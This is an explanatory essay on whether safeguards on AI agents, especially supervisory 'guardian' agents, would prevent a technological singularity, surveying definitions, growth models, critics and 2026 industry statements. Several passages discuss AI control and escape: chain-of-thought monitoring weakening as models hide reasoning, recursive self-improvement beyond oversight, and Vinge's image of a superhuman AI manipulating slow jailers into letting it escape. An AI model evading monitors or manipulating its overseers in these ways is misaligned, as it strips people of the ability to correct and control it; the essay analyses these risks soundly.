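# Will safeguards on AI agents prevent a technological singularity?

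## The claim and the argument behind it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control or foresight. In the most familiar account, AI systems become good enough at research to design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until people can no longer follow or steer the process. The idea dates from the 1950s and was long discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. By late 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing about it in public.

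The claim is that safeguards on AI agents, especially supervision by other AI agents, will prevent a technological singularity. This sounds like ordinary engineering prudence, but a person could agree that all the safeguards are prudent and still reject the prediction.

This version of the claim is reconstructed from statements about parts of it by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Alexandr Wang of Meta, and several academics. None of them asserts the whole claim.

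### Agents and the measures that restrain them

The word "agent" has a wide sense in computer science. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) describes an agent as an AI entity that takes in data about its surroundings, makes decisions by rules or logic, and acts to reach specific goals. The usual example of its simplest class of agent is a thermostat. The claim needs a narrower sense, in which an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. For example, someone asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a program. The agent searches the files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours, and the person may look only at the result.

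Adewumi and colleagues borrow a scale from 1990 that divides this kind of independence into three levels. A system at the first level achieves objectives that someone else has set. At the second level it can also adapt to changes in its environment, and at the third it develops its own objectives. They call a system "fully autonomous" only if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight, and they argue that AI must never have that status. The coding agent is probably at the second level, because a person set its objective, even though it may choose surprising means to achieve it. But they consider even a second-level autonomous weapon enough of an existential threat if no one responsible oversees it.

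It also matters where an agent runs. A company can deploy a model to customers, who reach it through an app or a programming interface. It can also use the model inside the company, including for research on the next model, which is called internal deployment. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors (in the strict sense, with no human involvement), would most likely begin inside the company, close to the code and computers used to build new models. Altman conceded in September 2026, in remarks that appear in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that the industry's older safety frameworks concentrated on the deployment of finished models and paid less attention to their development. He said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training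 by trial and reward) that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully.

In this claim, a safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or stops particular harmful or unauthorised actions by an agent. Examples include withholding the password to a payment system, running the agent on a machine with no internet connection, and requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. A supervisory agent is an AI safeguard that reviews what other agents do and reports or blocks actions it should not allow. The consultancy Gartner calls such a system a guardian agent. Supervisory agents are attractive largely because a company with thousands of agents running day and night could not hire enough people to read everything they do.

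Unlike safeguards on agents, pauses in training and caps on computing power slow the growth of AI capabilities whether or not any agent misbehaves. The claim does not rely on them.

### The four steps

The reasoning behind the claim goes like this:

1. A singularity would come about through agents acting outside human control.
2. Supervisory agents and other safeguards can stop such actions.
3. These safeguards will be in place wherever agents need them, and will keep up as agents improve.
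4. So no singularity will occur.

For step 4 to follow, step 1 must mean that a singularity could come about *only* through agents acting outside human control. If uncontrolled agents are merely one way for a singularity to begin, stopping them leaves the other ways open.

That claim is harder to defend than it looks. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture whose author stresses that the views are personal, describes a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and handle the manufacturing, all better than rivals that still employ people. Human involvement only slows such a company down, so its managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand over control. If the same happens across the world economy, people lose their primacy in commerce. No agent has to disobey anyone for this to happen. The owners authorise each handover, so a supervisory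 agent watching for unauthorised actions could find nothing to block. This is not yet a singularity, since the growth of technology would also have to escape human control, but it is close to one because these companies do their own research and development.

Step 2 requires only that safeguards can work, and one monitor catching one agent misbehaving is some evidence that they can. Step 3 is a much stronger claim because it covers every developer, every internal research project and every customer's server on which a dangerous agent might run. If a runaway process needs only one place to start, a single gap defeats the argument, however good supervision is on average.

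Step 3 also requires supervision to improve as agents do. One important kind of monitoring relies on researchers being able to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman has said that this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it. If he is right, this form of supervision will get worse as agents get better, and someone will have to invent a replacement in time.

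### What the word "prevent" adds

The four steps conclude that no singularity will occur. The claim is stronger, because safeguards prevent a singularity only if they make a difference to whether one happens. A levee prevents no floods if the river would never have flooded without it. So the claim needs a premise missing from the four steps, that without the safeguards a singularity would occur, or would at least have a real chance of occurring.

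If *p* is the chance of a singularity without the safeguards and *q* is the chance with them, the safeguards reduce the risk by *p* − *q*, which can never be more than *p*. To use invented figures, someone who puts *p* at 40% and *q* at 10% believes the safeguards reduce the risk by 30 percentage points. For someone who puts *p* at 1%, the reduction can be at most one point, even if the safeguards work perfectly.

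Some critics of the AI industry would put *p* very low. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026, in a post that Common Dreams quotes, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds across virtually all fields.) She sees the danger in the people who control the technology. Someone with her view could accept step 4 and still reject the claim, because they would think the safeguards had nothing to prevent.

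A singularity that arrived despite the safeguards would refute the claim, but decades without one would not confirm it, because diminishing returns in AI research could equally explain the absence. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to examine particular occasions when a safeguard stopped an agent and work out what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult even for a small incident.

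### What Altman, Brockman and Wang have said

The nearest thing to an endorsement from inside the industry is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November 2026 by Altman, the company's chief executive, and Brockman, its president. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the essay sets out two principles for shared industry standards, one of which is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they move past each of a series of capability thresholds. This is close to step 3, but Altman and Brockman propose it as a rule for companies to adopt, while the claim depends on a forecast that companies will follow it.

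Altman and Brockman's other principle is the ceiling on intelligence itself, which could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals people intend for it, could slip beyond human control. This makes it hard to cite them in support of the claim, because a perfectly aligned system would presumably not attempt anything that a supervisory agent should block. If they thought that stopping bad actions was enough, they would not need a ceiling as well. Altman had already written at the start of the month that keeping people in charge "should ultimately constrain AI progress", in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

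The proposal still lacks detail, as Altman admits. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. But perplexity may not show how hard a model is to supervise. OpenAI seems to recognise this, as it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

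Altman and Brockman give little reason to expect safeguards everywhere. According to NDTV Profit's account of their essay, OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow comparable standards. In September the company suspended training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, which it says came at a "real competitive cost". A company that accepts such a disadvantage alone has a constant reason to stop doing so. Altman told the United Nations Security Council the same month that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control. The Tribune's account of the speech also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had kept releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down.

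The position of Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is further from the claim. He posted a long warning on X on 22 November 2026, shortly after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude's help. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI could soon automate its own research and improve itself without human help. This inference relies on a proof that mathematicians were still checking at the time. Raj (2026) includes that caution in *Superintelligence is arriving*, but Wang's more excited readers did not always repeat it. The inference is also hard to reconcile with Wang's own remark that models still lack "domain-specific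 know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", since experiments are a large part of AI research.

TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. This amounts to denying step 3 for the most advanced systems. The word "unconstrained" leaves some room for control under constraints, and the next day Wang wrote that the path is "not inevitable" and pointed to a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg wants all AI developers to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people and customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. His proposal concerns how developers allocate computing power and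 would not involve a supervisor watching any agent.

Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the warning's main point but criticized what it left out. In a response reported by Common Dreams, he noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Fithian proposes to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an agreement with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September that would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist. People in this camp agree that a disaster is possible and avoidable, but they do not trust safeguards on agents to prevent it.

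### Speakers who say it has already begun, and one who distrusts the word

Elon Musk wrote "Welcome to the singularity" on X the same day as Wang's post. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that superintelligence had apparently arrived before level 5 self-driving (cars that can drive themselves in all conditions), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. His reply concerns what exists now, so it does not settle what may come later.

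Altman, too, had said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He cannot have meant that growth had already escaped human control, because his November essay would then have come too late. The computer scientist Grady Booch has called the concept "sufficiently imprecise", and so full of emotional and historical baggage, that it is hard to discuss rationally. If Booch is right, step 4 is too imprecise to be true or false, regardless of what supervisory agents can do.

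## What a technological singularity is

The word's history explains part of the imprecision that Booch complained of. Four writers did most to shape its meaning, and the later ones quoted the earlier ones approvingly but did not mean the same thing by it.

### Four definitions

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is Ulam's summary, which may not preserve von Neumann's wording and does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann as saying that humanity's interests might change and its present curiosity about science might cease, so the change they had in mind may have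 been partly cultural.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way a singularity could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He welcomed this prospect, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

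In his most famous line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Several later writers quote the line without the condition. But the condition shows that Good treated the explosion and the control of it as separate, since machines could improve one another at a rising pace and still be docile.

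Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* refines Good's idea by distinguishing three types according to what the machines would have to improve. In a software explosion, better AI programs are enough to keep progress accelerating. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI-driven improvements in chip design, and a full-stack explosion needs them in chip manufacture too. Software has the shortest delays, because training a model takes less time than building a factory.

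In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". He wrote that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might come about: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, he expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

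Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought forecasting would fail there and people would have to discard their models of the world. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, has "our old models" instead of "our models", which leaves more room for new ones. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) later described the event as creating, or becoming, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

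The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity by the pace of change. *The Six Epochs* (2005) describes it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil bases this on what he presented in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) as a general law of evolution, including the evolution of technology. According to this law, each stage provides better methods for creating the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil expects another to replace it. He estimated that the overall pace of innovation was doubling every decade, which would make it 1,024 times faster after a century.

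Kurzweil wrote in the 2001 essay that progress "will literally get out of our control", but in the 2005 chapter he wrote, "We will gain power over our fates." These statements are consistent only if "our" in the first refers to unenhanced human beings and "we" in the second refers to people who have merged with their technology. Anyone who declined to merge would have reason to call the same event a loss of control.

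### Where the versions conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted these ideas into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, "accelerating change", is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's school, the "event horizon", is that minds smarter than ours will produce a future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict a superhuman mind would have to be at least as smart. The core claim of the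 "intelligence explosion" school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, is that greater intelligence can improve intelligence further. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process surges to superintelligence before it reaches a physical limit.

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, but the strong claims mostly contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to become smarter than people well before 2099, yet extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to that year. Vinge's school would object to any prediction about the period after AI surpasses people. Good's school would object that the forecaster assumes progress at the pace of human engineers when machines would be doing the engineering.

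*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, several of which fit none of Yudkowsky's schools. One is a shift to a new form of organisation, much as single cells once combined into animals. By this definition, there may already have been several singularities. The economist Robin Hanson modelled the history of the human economy as three periods of steady exponential growth, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the first, 909 years in the second and 6.3 years in the third, with fairly abrupt changes between them.

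In another of Sandberg's meanings, nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's, the singularity is the inflexion point of a long S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Theodore Modis, a physicist, collected evolutionary turning points from many sources and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the pace of change was doubling every decade. Neither plot is strong evidence, because, as Sandberg notes, people have more data on recent events and find them more dramatic, so the milestones they list will tend to cluster near the present whether or not progress is accelerating.

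### Three growth curves

Much of the mathematics in Sandberg's overview comes down to one equation:

X′ = g·X^φ

X is the amount of knowledge or technology, X′ is how fast it grows, and g is a positive constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, X grows exponentially, so it always takes the same time to double and is finite on every date. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and X goes to infinity at a definite date, which is a finite-time singularity. If φ is between 0 and 1, X keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

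Growth that levels off follows a different equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a growth constant and K is a ceiling. While X is small, growth is almost exponential. As X approaches K, K − X shrinks towards zero and growth stops. K might stand for the total amount of useful knowledge there is to find.

A quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years. If the first doubling takes a year but each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the second takes 0.8 years, the third 0.64 and the fourth 0.512. In total, *n* doublings take 5 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) years, so ten doublings, which multiply the quantity by 1,024, take about 4.5 years. The total stays below five years however many doublings follow, so the quantity grows without limit as year five approaches. In the equation, this corresponds to a φ of about 1.32.

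The table compares these two curves with one that starts at almost the same rate as steady doubling but has a ceiling of 100.

| Years elapsed | Steady yearly doubling | Each doubling takes 80% as long | Levels off at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 148 | 14 |
| 4.9 | 30 | about 190,000 | 23 |
| 5 | 32 | no finite value | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | none | 91 |

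For the first two years, the curves are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the differences between them. The steady and levelling curves remain fairly similar for about four years.

No physical quantity can follow the middle column to the end. The 79th doubling would have to take less than a second, and by then the quantity would be about 3 × 10²³ times its starting value. Growth that depended on experiments, factories or electricity could not happen that quickly. Steady exponential growth also meets limits, but later. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, the volume it reached would grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. The limit on information is further off, but a one-kilogram object one metre across can hold at most roughly 10⁴³ bits.

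World population is a real example. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the form N = C/(T − t) to two thousand years of population history. N is the number of people, t is the date, C is a constant, and T is the date on which N becomes infinite. Such models assume that more people make more inventions, and that more inventions can feed more people. The fitted value of T was Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed with some eight billion people alive. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite and was using the equation to illustrate a point.

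Still, the curve matched population growth for more than two centuries. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* tested the idea again with data up to 2023 and found that growth entered this pattern around 1700, and that the pattern extrapolates to an infinite population in 2030. But population stopped following the curve after about 1970, only ten years after von Foerster and his co-authors published it.

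Some critics dismiss the singularity because nothing can grow to infinity. Sandberg answers that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take as a sign of where those theories stop applying. An infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that something left out of the model will take over before the date arrives. This could happen late enough that growth is already enormous. If the quantity in the table's middle column left its curve after 40 doublings, it would have grown about a trillionfold in under five years. Kurzweil wrote that the growth rates would "still be finite" and would only look like a rupture to people without enhancements.

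Models of AI research easily produce curves that reach infinity in a finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed one in which computing power per dollar improves faster as the research community grows, and AI systems count as members of that community. Sandberg worked out some cases in which computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. With one level of spending on AI, the model reaches infinity about 4.6 years after machines come close to human ability. With a hundredth of that spending, it still reaches infinity, but after about 21.5 years.

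### Speed and control

A technological singularity is popularly defined as technological growth that accelerates beyond human control. This definition combines acceleration with loss of control, but either can occur without the other. People control the growth if their decision to slow, redirect or stop it would take effect, even if they cannot predict each step. Hardly anyone could have predicted the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but its operators could have switched it off.

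Rapid growth in AI capabilities threatens control when people can't make decisions fast enough to keep up. Suppose a government takes a year to agree on a rule. If capabilities double every year, they will have doubled once by the time the rule is agreed. If they double every month, the systems the rule covers will be 4,096 times as capable as those the officials first considered. The same growth would be less dangerous if officials could act within a week. Speed can therefore contribute to a loss of control, but it isn't enough to cause one by itself, and people can also lose control slowly.

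Suppose a company's AI systems double their research output every month. The company's directors must approve each new model, and when they halt the work for six weeks, it stays halted. This growth is fast, but people still direct it. It meets Kurzweil's definition if the effects on human life are deep enough. It meets Good's definition if machines do the designing, whether or not they are docile. Under the popular definition there has been no singularity, because the directors can still stop the process. Computing has been a milder example of such growth for most of its history. By Kurzweil's figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, while people decided what to build.

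A slow loss of control gives the reverse result. Sandberg describes a model called "linear takeover", based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year, without accelerating. Because people are poor at noticing differences among systems less capable than themselves, the machines seem to make no progress for a long time and then to pass quickly through the human range. Owners might also gradually hand over their companies, as in the lecture that OpenAI published, until no human decision affects them. Vinge would call this a singularity because superhuman minds exist. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) presumably would too, because in *Singularity Hypotheses* the term covers any "event or phase that will radically change human civilization". The popular definition excludes it, and so does Kurzweil's if the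 pace of change stays ordinary. Yet it seems odd to say that safeguards have succeeded merely because the economy grows at 3% a year, when people no longer decide anything important.

A fast rise that levels off is harder to classify because much depends on where it stops. Suppose AI capabilities grow a thousandfold in two years and then reach a limit. If that limit is far above human ability, Good's explosion has happened, and people may have lost control before the curve flattened. Yudkowsky's strong version of the explosion expects such a limit. If the limit is below human ability, Vinge would say that no singularity happened. He described a case in which engineers fail to automate the design of more complex hardware, its performance levels off in the early 2000s, and no machine ever wakes up. He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age, but that it would also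 be "an end of progress". For anyone who puts the singularity at the inflexion point, both cases count, because growth stops accelerating in each.

### What a safeguard would have to prevent

If a singularity means a quantity that actually becomes infinite, physics already prevents it and no safeguard is needed. Under Kurzweil's definition, safeguards would have to prevent growth in every technology that contributes to the singularity. Stopping an agent from stealing data or deleting files would do little to prevent the growth he describes, because that growth comes from ordinary, permitted innovation.

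Preventing the singularity in Ulam's remark would be a similarly broad task, since the remark concerns technology in general and its effect on human life. Von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this one technology at a time. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he observed that even smaller technological changes than those then expected had profoundly transformed political and social relationships. In a passage collected at organism.earth, he warned that inhibiting one especially obnoxious technology will not resolve the crisis. He argued that technologies and their underlying sciences depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would be enough. His argument applies to any attempt to remove the danger by restraining a single kind of machine, though he was not writing about AI agents.

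To prevent Vinge's singularity, a safeguard would have to stop superhuman intelligence from arising at all. Supervising AI agents addresses only some of his four routes to it and would not prevent improvements to the human brain. Vinge also doubted that a superhuman mind could be restrained once it existed. He compared it to a prisoner locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the jailers, and over some years the prisoner could surely invent "helpful advice" that led to an escape. He expected rules built into the machine to fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able, so competitors would build machines without them. He thought laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

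The prison argument assumes that the jailers are slower than the system they hold. A supervisory agent could run as fast as the system it watches, but people would then have to trust the supervisor. The argument about rules assumes that safety rules make a system much less capable, which Vinge asserted but did not show.

Under Good's definition, people could aim to prevent the explosion, or only to satisfy Good's condition by keeping the machines docile while it goes ahead. Preventing it requires stopping machines from designing better machines, even when their owners have asked them to. Safeguards on actions are much better suited to keeping machines docile, but if they succeed at that, the singularity in Good's sense still happens and people survive it.

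The claim that safeguards will prevent a singularity is most likely to hold under the popular definition, which requires both acceleration and a loss of control. A safeguard would only have to prevent one of them. Even if growth were as fast as Kurzweil expects, it would not be a singularity in this sense as long as people could still stop it. For people to be able to stop it, the safeguard would have to keep working as the systems improved, and someone would have to be able to order a halt to research that broke no rules.

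## Whether the concept is too vague to use

Using one definition consistently would answer part of Booch's complaint, but a clear definition can still rest on a confused idea. Some critics say that intelligence isn't the kind of thing that could explode. Others say that "superintelligence" conflates what a system can do with what it can bring about in the world. When prominent people announce that the singularity has already begun, it is fair to ask what evidence would have counted against their claim.

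### Whether intelligence is one quantity

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. His case against Good's idea goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A brain works as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, so there is no such thing as general intelligence.
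2. At present, people's environment limits their intelligence more than their brains do.
3. Most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in civilisation.
4. No single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own.
5. So a machine that redesigned its own "brain" would not set off an explosion.

In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello reproduces Chollet's summary of the first three premises. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the fourth, that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet calls this "a purely empirical statement" because billions of people have lived and none has done it.

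The fourth premise is the weakest. Hardly anyone tried to design an intelligence before the 1950s, so billions of lives do not amount to billions of attempts. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the third. If most human intelligence belongs to civilisation, an AI system should not be compared with one brain working alone, because the system can draw on the same libraries and software as everyone else. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model has something closer to a research community than to a lone brain.

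An intelligence explosion could happen even if the first premise is entirely true. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but his argument needs only one of them, designing machines. Suppose AI systems become good at the tasks that make up AI research, such as writing code and choosing experiments. If their research produces systems that are better still at those tasks, the cycle of improvement can continue even if the systems are bad at diplomacy. Whether it speeds up depends on diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Chollet's second premise still has some force here, because AI research also depends on its environment. Even a very clever researcher needs computing power and time for experiments.

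This reply narrows the conclusion, because an explosion in the ability to do AI research need not be an explosion in other abilities. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, the philosopher David Chalmers's well-known argument for the singularity conflates the ability to design things with intelligence. Even if AI systems excel at AI research, concluding that this will lead to minds that surpass people in every field requires the further premise that these systems could build others that are good at the remaining tasks. That seems plausible for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but less obvious for medicine, where someone has to wait and see what happens to the patients.

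Chollet's objection also applies to the growth curves, which assume a quantity X that can double. If intelligence has no natural unit, "twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning, and whether the curve accelerates depends on the scale. Altman (2025) unintentionally gave an example in the post "Three Observations". He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of a steady rise in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Suppose a company multiplies its resources by ten every year, from 10 units to 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Intelligence on this logarithmic scale rises in a straight line, from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, while the resources grow exponentially and the economic value grows faster still.

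All three curves describe the same machines, so anyone who says that AI progress is accelerating has to say what is accelerating, preferably using a measure that is meaningful on its own, such as the computing power a program needs to reach a fixed result. Doing this answers Chollet's objection, which still applies to anyone who predicts only that "intelligence" will grow without limit.

### Ability and power

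Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton, object to a different confusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they propose to think of AI as they think of electricity and the internet, which transformed society and were still "normal" in their sense. They don't deny that AI will matter a great deal. Their argument about control can be put in four steps:

1. A system's ability is what it can do, for example in a test. Its power is what it can change in the world.
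2. Ability turns into power only when people build products from it, adopt them and reorganise their work around them.
3. Those changes are slow, and people make choices throughout about what to hand over.
4. So a rise in ability does not by itself bring a loss of control.

The word "superintelligence" hides the gap between steps 1 and 2. According to Fast Feed's *Here's why we need to start thinking of AI as "normal"*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against such "incoherent" terms. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kalish uses a diagram from the pair's essay to explain the disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence roughly equate a more capable model with a more powerful one, so they look for ways to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor look for safety mainly in institutions, incentives and the design of regulation.

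Their positive view relies on a theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing a method, making a product from it, and the product's spread. A large language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product made from it. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps, and people adapt what they do to the new tool only later. He stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it will be useful. In a companion guide from September 2025, which daily.dev summarises, he and Kapoor respond to the point that anyone can now open an AI tool instantly. They say this access is different from meaningful integration, which still takes time.

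Musk gave one of the better answers to this in an interview whose transcript The Singju Post (2026) published in January. He agreed that there is "a lot of inertia". By his estimate, AI could already do about half of white-collar work, yet people carry on as before. But he expects competition to end this, because companies run entirely by AI will "demolish" the others, which he compares to a spreadsheet in which someone still works out a single cell by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor also take incentives seriously, but Musk's argument about them supports the opposite conclusion. Kalish mentions that the profit motive and the arms race between the United States and China might also weaken the obstacles sooner. None of this shows how fast that will happen, and Musk's estimate of what AI can already do is only his impression.

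*AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of jumping from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to its continuity with past technologies, and from there to its being normal. The essay grants that the effects may be gradual "at first" and that the policy conclusions may be right, but rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The criticism of the inference seems fair, because we would expect a slow start both from a normal technology and from one whose effects later accelerate sharply.

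Slow diffusion protects the wider economy, but an AI company that uses its own model for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) says that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about diffusion, and Good's explosion could still happen inside an AI company.

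Their distinction still allows superintelligence to be defined by a list of tasks, without mentioning power. It also helps in interpreting people who use the word loosely. Altman has written that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who ever lived, and his reason was that hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day. That kind of power comes from adoption and is very little evidence of how intelligent ChatGPT is.

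### Altman's and Musk's announcements

That remark comes from Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025. The essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," but never defines the singularity. Electrek (2026) collected statements from early 2026 in which Musk said that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year. When asked for his timeline in the January interview, he replied, "We're in the singularity."

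The table compares both men's words with the definitions already discussed and with the looser definition in the Axios article, where the singularity is the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution.

| Version | Altman, June 2025 | Musk, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth beyond human control | Not met: he wants society to decide on "broad bounds" for AI | Partly: he says he can't stop AI but can try to steer it |
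| Good: machines design better machines at a rising pace | Not met: he sees only a "larval version" of self-improvement | Not met: two months later he says it is "not yet fully automated" |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence exists | Not met: humanity is "close to building" it | Not met: he expects human-level AI in 2026 and AI beyond all humans combined by 2030 |
| Vinge: forecasting fails | Not met: he forecasts events in 2026, 2027 and the 2030s | He says so, then makes forecasts |
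| Kurzweil: change so fast and deep that it transforms life irreversibly | Not yet: people still die of disease and few talk to AI all day | Not yet: free medical care and robot surgeons are still to come |
| Axios: machines begin accelerating their own evolution | Met | Probably met |

Only the weakest version of the singularity fits both announcements. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so by that standard the singularity began long before ChatGPT.

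Altman's essay is closest in spirit to Kurzweil because it describes "one smooth curve" of exponential progress that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But an exponential curve looks like that from every point on it. If something doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times larger in ten years and was 1,024 times smaller ten years ago, whether the year is 1950 or 2025. A smooth exponential therefore has no event horizon to be past, and Altman's description would have been equally correct in any year.

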